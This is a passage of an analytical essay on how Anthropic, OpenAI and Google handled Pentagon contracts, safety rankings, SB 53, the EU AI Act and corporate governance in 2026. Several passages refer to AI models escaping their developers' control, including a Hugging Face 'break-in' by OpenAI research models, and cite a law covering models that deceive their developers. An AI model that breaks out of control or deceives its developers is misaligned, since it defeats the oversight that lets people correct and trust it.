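The Washington court upheld that designation three weeks later. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen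 Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (WTOP, *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute*, 2026).

The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about how much evidence judges should demand when officials invoke national security. The Washington court showed early reluctance to intervene. In April it weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

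Anthropic argues that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number on which to base a forecast. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while the California judgment prevents the wider boycott.

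### What refusing cost Anthropic

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the larger danger was that other customers would leave. More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns about the designation, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. It estimated the possible loss in 2026 at several billion dollars.

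Anthropic made these forecasts while asking a court for protection, and it assumed that all the government's measures would stand. Lin blocked the measures within a month, and Anthropic's record share sale still went ahead in November. But Amodei couldn't have known in February that a judge would step in, so the refusal tested Anthropic's priorities more than the short delay over Mythos Preview did.

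Amodei conducted the negotiations by email and announced the refusal himself. No public record exists of a board vote on it or of advice from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees didn't yet hold a majority of the board. The board may well have supported him, since he stayed in charge and maintained the refusal through months of litigation. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

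### OpenAI's contract and OpenAI's description of it

Altman announced OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon on February 27. According to *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, he wrote that the Pentagon agreed with OpenAI's principles on mass surveillance and human responsibility for force, and that "we put them into our agreement". The next day OpenAI published extracts from the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), so readers can compare them with Altman's description.

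| Subject | OpenAI's description | Contract terms it published |
|---|---|---|
| General use | More guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's | "All lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and safety and oversight procedures |
| Autonomous weapons | No use of its technology to direct them | No independent direction of them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
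| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information; from March 2, no intentional domestic surveillance |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not covered without a new agreement | Not in the published extracts |
| Later changes in the law | Today's standards continue to apply | One weapons directive cited by date; the clause on human control has no date |

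The widest gap between OpenAI's description of its contract and the published wording concerns weapons. OpenAI describes a ban, but the contract restricts autonomous weapons only where another rule already requires human control. The Pentagon directive cited in the contract requires testing and appropriate human judgment but doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, the clause might no longer apply. OpenAI says the contract locks in the policy as it stood in February. The full contract may do so, but the published wording doesn't clearly do it.

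The terms on surveillance are better. The March additions specifically cover tracking people with personal data bought from companies, which is close to what Amodei had worried about. But the word "intentionally" could still allow agencies to collect Americans' information while looking for something else.

OpenAI relies less on the contract's wording than on technical control. It provides the model only through the cloud, runs and updates its own safety software, and keeps security-cleared staff involved. Anthropic had stricter terms but couldn't detect a violation. OpenAI argues that its limits are therefore easier to enforce, which is plausible because a filter can block a request that a contract can only forbid. It also says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the device. Cloud-only access rules out a drone that carries the model, but perhaps not a system that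 sends targets to a weapon from a data centre.

This control protects people only if OpenAI is willing to use it. OpenAI would have to block something its customer considered lawful, weeks or months after seeing how that customer treated a supplier that objected. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published.

The agreement also weakens the government's case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that a supplier could change a model during an operation. Anthropic couldn't do that, but OpenAI can update the filters around its models while the Pentagon is using them. The Pentagon presumably trusted OpenAI not to interfere because OpenAI had accepted its terms.

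Altman conceded within days that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and that it looked opportunistic. Some users deleted ChatGPT in protest, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in March because she thought surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be designated a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every developer the same terms.

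It is unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had any part in the decision. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed the contract. If the contract counted as a safety and security decision, the mission-only rule required OpenAI's directors to ignore the revenue and the risk of being treated like Anthropic.

### Google signs while its staff object

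In late April Google extended an existing contract, worth about $200 million, to cover the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon is allowed to use Gemini there for "any lawful government purpose". Google hasn't published the contract, and most of what is known comes from The Information, which cited one unnamed person (The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*).

Google reportedly cannot veto lawful uses of its AI (Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business*, 2026), and torre.news' *Google inks Pentagon AI deal* reported that the Pentagon can ask it to adjust its safety filters. If both accounts are right, Google has neither Anthropic's contractual limits nor OpenAI's declared freedom to run its own safeguards. A Google spokesperson said the company believes AI shouldn't be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate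 human oversight (Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*), but no known term of the contract holds the Pentagon to that position.

Google did turn down a more specific weapons project. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. An internal review can evidently still stop a project at Google, though it is unclear which of its councils conducted this one. The distinction between a general-purpose model and a weapon is reasonable for most customers, but it is less reassuring on a classified network, where Google may not learn what the Pentagon has connected the model to.

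More than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified work. The newsletter Memorandum reported that they included over 20 directors and vice presidents from DeepMind and Google's cloud business. In their letter, they objected to "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses, including lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (Tech Newsday, *Google signs Pentagon AI deal despite internal employee opposition*, 2026). Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, defended the contract to staff the day after the employees sent the letter (Miller, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, 2026). No public account describes a role for Hassabis, Alphabet's board or the AGI councils in the decision.

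In 2018 a staff revolt made Google give up Maven. By 2026 a refusal would have achieved less, because OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to supply models for classified use. It might also have lost Google more business. Google could easily have done without the contract itself, which was worth about 0.2% of Alphabet's annual profit. But its managers had watched the government try to drive Anthropic's customers away, and Google sells far more to federal agencies and their contractors than one Gemini contract.

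## Do people, mission and structure explain the differences?

The most detailed outside comparison, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), ranks Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published it in July. The index grades nine AI developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected the evidence, and seven outside experts gave the grades. The experts included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode.

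| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety (plans for controlling far more capable AI) | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall, out of 4.3 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind got the same letter grade, but OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and Google DeepMind avoided a C- by 0.01, so their scores differ by 0.27. That gap is not very reliable, because the experts chose their own weights and not all of them graded every area. If four people graded each area, one who marked OpenAI a full letter lower than the others did would lower its score by 0.25 points.

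### What the scorecards reward

The experts relied mainly on what companies publish and on their answers to the institute's survey, which all three completed. The institute assumes that official reports are truthful, and acknowledges that it can't assess some important practices, such as spending to protect models from theft, because companies rarely disclose them. A careful company could still lose points on two of the indicators: whether it answered the survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

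Disclosure can also hurt a company's grade. OpenAI was the only developer to explain how its outside testing related to internal deployment. It revealed that some outside tests finished only after many employees were already using the model, and the experts criticised it for this. Anthropic was also the only company whose military work the experts explicitly counted against it. They cited a reported link between Claude and a strike on a school, although Anthropic was the company that had refused the Pentagon's terms.

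The index's evidence stops at June 3, 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in. The index also can't show that a company's structure makes it safer, because structure already counts toward the governance grade. Without that grade, Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind shrinks from about 0.6 points to about 0.5, using the lowest score each letter grade allows, and the companies stay in the same order.

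A newer, much narrower assessment is the index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1. It measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines five sets of tests, one of which uses common tricks for getting around refusals. Refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones, but a model that refused everything would still do badly. The index scores individual models, not companies, and has no panel of judges.

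Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through the same developer services that customers use. The results help businesses choose a model, but they are weak evidence of how a developer behaves before release. A company could score very well on refusals and still lose control of its research models, as OpenAI did when it tested them without some of those safeguards.

### Three explanations

The companies may behave differently because of their formal structure, the beliefs of their leaders and staff, or outside pressures such as competition, customers and the law. All three explanations predict that a company will sometimes delay a model, so a delay alone doesn't help to choose between them.

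| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal structure | Behaviour changes when legal powers change, and survives a change of leader | Companies with similar structures behave very differently |
| Beliefs | Behaviour changes when the people change | Leaders with different beliefs make the same choices |
| Outside pressure | Companies in the same position make similar choices, whoever runs or owns them | Companies in the same position make different choices |

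Meta, like Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation with founder control, and no outside body protects a safety mission at either company. Yet Meta scored 1.32 on the Future of Life Institute's index, 0.69 below Google DeepMind. That is slightly more than the gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose structures have little in common. DeepMind's founders were worried about advanced AI before Google bought the company, so beliefs may explain the difference between Meta and Google DeepMind better than structure does.

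The companies' record on promises to pause suggests that outside pressure matters more than people, mission or structure. Google DeepMind is part of a corporation, OpenAI is under a nonprofit and Anthropic has a purpose trust, yet all three weakened their promises within about a year of one another, and each cited what competitors might do. Anthropic held out longest, which may reflect its founders' beliefs. But the Future of Life Institute quotes an expert who thought that Anthropic's retreat "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

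The Pentagon demanded that the companies allow any lawful use of their models, and only Anthropic refused. This is the best evidence that beliefs explain the differences between them. If structure were the explanation, OpenAI would have been at least as likely to refuse, because its directors must ignore revenue when they decide safety questions, while the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust didn't yet have a majority. Amodei's convictions explain the refusal more easily. The companies didn't face quite the same pressure, however, since Google signed after seeing how the government had treated Anthropic.

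OpenAI's conduct in 2026 again suggests that pressure influenced its decisions. It restarted its hacking tests in July despite warnings, then delayed one flagship model and cancelled another within three months. Altman was in charge throughout, and the nonprofit's legal powers did not change. But OpenAI had since suffered a public failure and come under investigation. Its leaders may also have learned from the break-in and changed their beliefs.

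Some of the most important decisions fit the competing explanations equally well. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 is what we would expect from leaders who fear AI, a board with some protection from investors, or a company with leading models and more than $100 billion in new cash. Google DeepMind began releasing models faster after Kavukcuoglu took over, but it had also fallen behind, which was probably one reason for the change of leader.

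### The legal minimum

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the companies' system of voluntary safety pledges had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement. The two main legal standards so far are California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act, which has a code of practice for general-purpose models.

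California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers all three companies. Large developers must publish a safety framework, explain in it how they govern internal use, and review it every year. They largely decide what the framework contains, but they must follow it. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, so a very capable model trained with less could fall outside some of its rules.

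According to the National Law Review, developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models every three months. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). Anthropic spent about $1 million on staff every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

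The reports won't help the public compare the companies, because SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests. The state will publish annual summaries from January 2027, but the law firm ZwillGen notes that these will be anonymised and combined.

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in also suggests that SB 53 has limits. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the newer SB 53. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Many of OpenAI's roughly 80 incidents might fit neither description. Not For Private Gain mentions a separate claim that OpenAI broke California's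 AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier model.

The EU's AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed but Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to assess severe risks before release and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue, which for Alphabet would be more than $10 billion.

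Neither law requires a developer to get permission before it releases a model. The most forceful government intervention of 2026 used export controls instead. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June, within days of Claude Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model on national security grounds, and that it later imposed similar restrictions on an OpenAI model. There is no public record of OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust doing anything as drastic.

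These laws apply to all three companies, so they help explain why the companies publish similar documents but not why they made different choices. OpenAI is a partial exception because it also made enforceable promises to two attorneys general.

### Can mission guardians do too much?

Critics usually worry that bodies like the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust will be too weak. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026), Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and Harvard doctoral candidate Idan Reiter argue that they may also be too strong. They call people "guardians" if they can override investors for the sake of a social mission and answer only to themselves. The mission is too open-ended for a company to reward guardians for achieving it, and investors can't replace guardians who do damage.

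Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a separate board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disputes privately for about twenty years. In July 2021 the directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Gioino reports that several American states sold almost $1 billion of pension investments in Unilever.

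The directors also failed to prevent the sales they opposed, since in 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians hurt investors and also set back their own mission. They put OpenAI's dismissal of Altman in November 2023 in the same category, because he returned, most of the directors left, and several safety-minded researchers later went to rival companies.

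The chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk are weak counterexamples, although mission-driven bodies have controlled both for decades without a crisis comparable to OpenAI's. Hershey's trust needs profits to pay for a school, and Novo Nordisk's foundation needs them to pay for research, so both usually want what investors want. The OpenAI Foundation's mission, by contrast, may require it to stop a profitable product.

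Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's arrangement because stockholders can override the trust. They call this power a "kill switch" and expect it to keep trustees reasonable. The paper dates from May 2026, before the founders had their controlling share, so other people may now hold that power. At the time, some board decisions also needed the votes of 61% of the directors or the consent of a director elected by investors. The trust's four of the seven seats made up 57%, so it could block those decisions but not make them alone.

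The warning is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Fried and Reiter found only two companies whose guardians investors couldn't remove, and Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Gioino reports that Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the boycott announcement. But Unilever warned about rising costs the same week, and the following January investors reacted badly to its bid for a GlaxoSmithKline business. The OpenAI case is also uncertain. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons other than safety.

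*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. It argues that a company with a social mission is in danger when its only stockholder is a parent company with different motives and nobody to restrain it. On this view, the directors needed more protection from Unilever. Of the three AI companies, DeepMind has the history most like Ben & Jerry's. Its founders also sold to a large corporation and asked for a special board, but they lost their independence without a public fight.

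### Why not leave it to shareholders?

The case for guardians starts from the fact that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn $20 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage to other people. If the damage bankrupted the company, its shareholders would lose $1 trillion. A 1% chance of that is an average loss of $10 billion, so they would still gain $10 billion on average. Society as a whole would lose $30 billion on average, because the average damage would be $50 billion. Directors who answer only to shareholders would have a financial reason to release the model.

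A pension fund with small stakes in almost every large company would lose money if one of them harmed the others, so it should want more caution than a founder whose fortune is in one stock. But the fund would need to know about the risk, and fund managers rarely examine individual products.

Anthropic's lawyers gave a related reason for the trust on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023. They argued that the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies didn't yet restrain AI developers. SB 53 and the European rules have weakened that argument a little, but neither is a substitute for someone inside the company who can block a release.

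A kill switch brings back part of the problem that guardians are meant to solve. Fried and Reiter accept that it makes guardians less able to protect society, but they doubt that stockholders would remove guardians when humanity was really at risk. Stockholders might not believe the warning, though, especially if the evidence was technical and the model was earning billions.

The investment firm Variant's *AI Governance* suggests making the mission more precise instead. A company could promise to release its most advanced models only after a named safety test, and give a mission body the right to block a release that breaks the promise. A court could then check whether the body had acted within its powers, which answers part of Fried and Reiter's complaint that guardians can do as they like. However, a test precise enough for a court may be out of date within months.

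Competition limits what even a well-designed oversight body can achieve. Fried and Reiter point out that if one company's guardians stop a profitable project, its engineers can take the idea elsewhere and companies without guardians can pursue it. A guardian at one company therefore does the most good when that company is well ahead, or when the law holds its rivals to the same standard.

### Should founders' extra votes expire?

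Founders with extra votes can also resist shareholders, and they usually have money at stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that many index funds and governance advocates have opposed giving founders extra votes at other companies, while supporters say it lets leaders plan beyond the next quarter.

Many investors would accept extra votes for founders for a limited period. In 2018 the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, asked the main American exchanges to require that unequal votes end within seven years of a listing unless shareholders agree to extend them. The reasoning is that investors can judge a founder's abilities at the listing but can't predict what the founder will be like twenty years later, when he or she may have lost interest or sold most of their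 stock. Google listed in 2004, so this rule would have ended Page and Brin's voting majority in 2011 unless other shareholders had voted to keep it.

Anthropic's controlling share has no end date, though it disappears if too few founders remain. A seven-year limit would expire in 2033, when the models will probably be far more powerful. For safety, that could be the worst time to hand control to ordinary shareholders. Anthropic's lawyers designed the trust on the assumption that models would become more powerful, and made the majority needed to override it grow over time. But how well a permanent arrangement works depends on the people who hold the votes. Requiring both the trust and the public shareholders to approve an extension every seven years would provide a check on the founders without giving investors the final word.

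### Three companies that aren't independent

Three companies can be ranked in only six ways, so a theory with no merit would still have a one-in-six chance of matching the actual ranking. There are also at least as many plausible explanations for their differences as there are companies. Changes within one company over time are better evidence, but several things usually change at once.

The companies also influence one another through shared investors and former colleagues, and Anthropic searched for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI had disclosed one. *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Just Signalled Who Really Sets AI's Rules* (2026), a newsletter from The Business Index, reported in September that the three had been discussing safety rules for weeks. If they then adopt the same safeguard, it may be because of those talks rather than because each responded separately to the same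 pressure.

The effects of structure are hard to separate from those of belief, because people choose structures that suit their beliefs. Anthropic's founders created the trust because they were already worried about AI. OpenAI is a better test of whether structure matters on its own, because its leaders proposed ending the nonprofit's control in 2024 and two attorneys general pressed them to keep it. If the Foundation ever stops a model that Altman wants to release, that would be evidence that structure has an effect his beliefs can't explain.

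Unequal disclosure may be the hardest problem to fix. OpenAI has disclosed the most incidents, but the California Attorney General alleges that it answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is true, even a state that can demand documents can't yet reconstruct what happened there. Outside researchers comparing all three companies have much less to work with.
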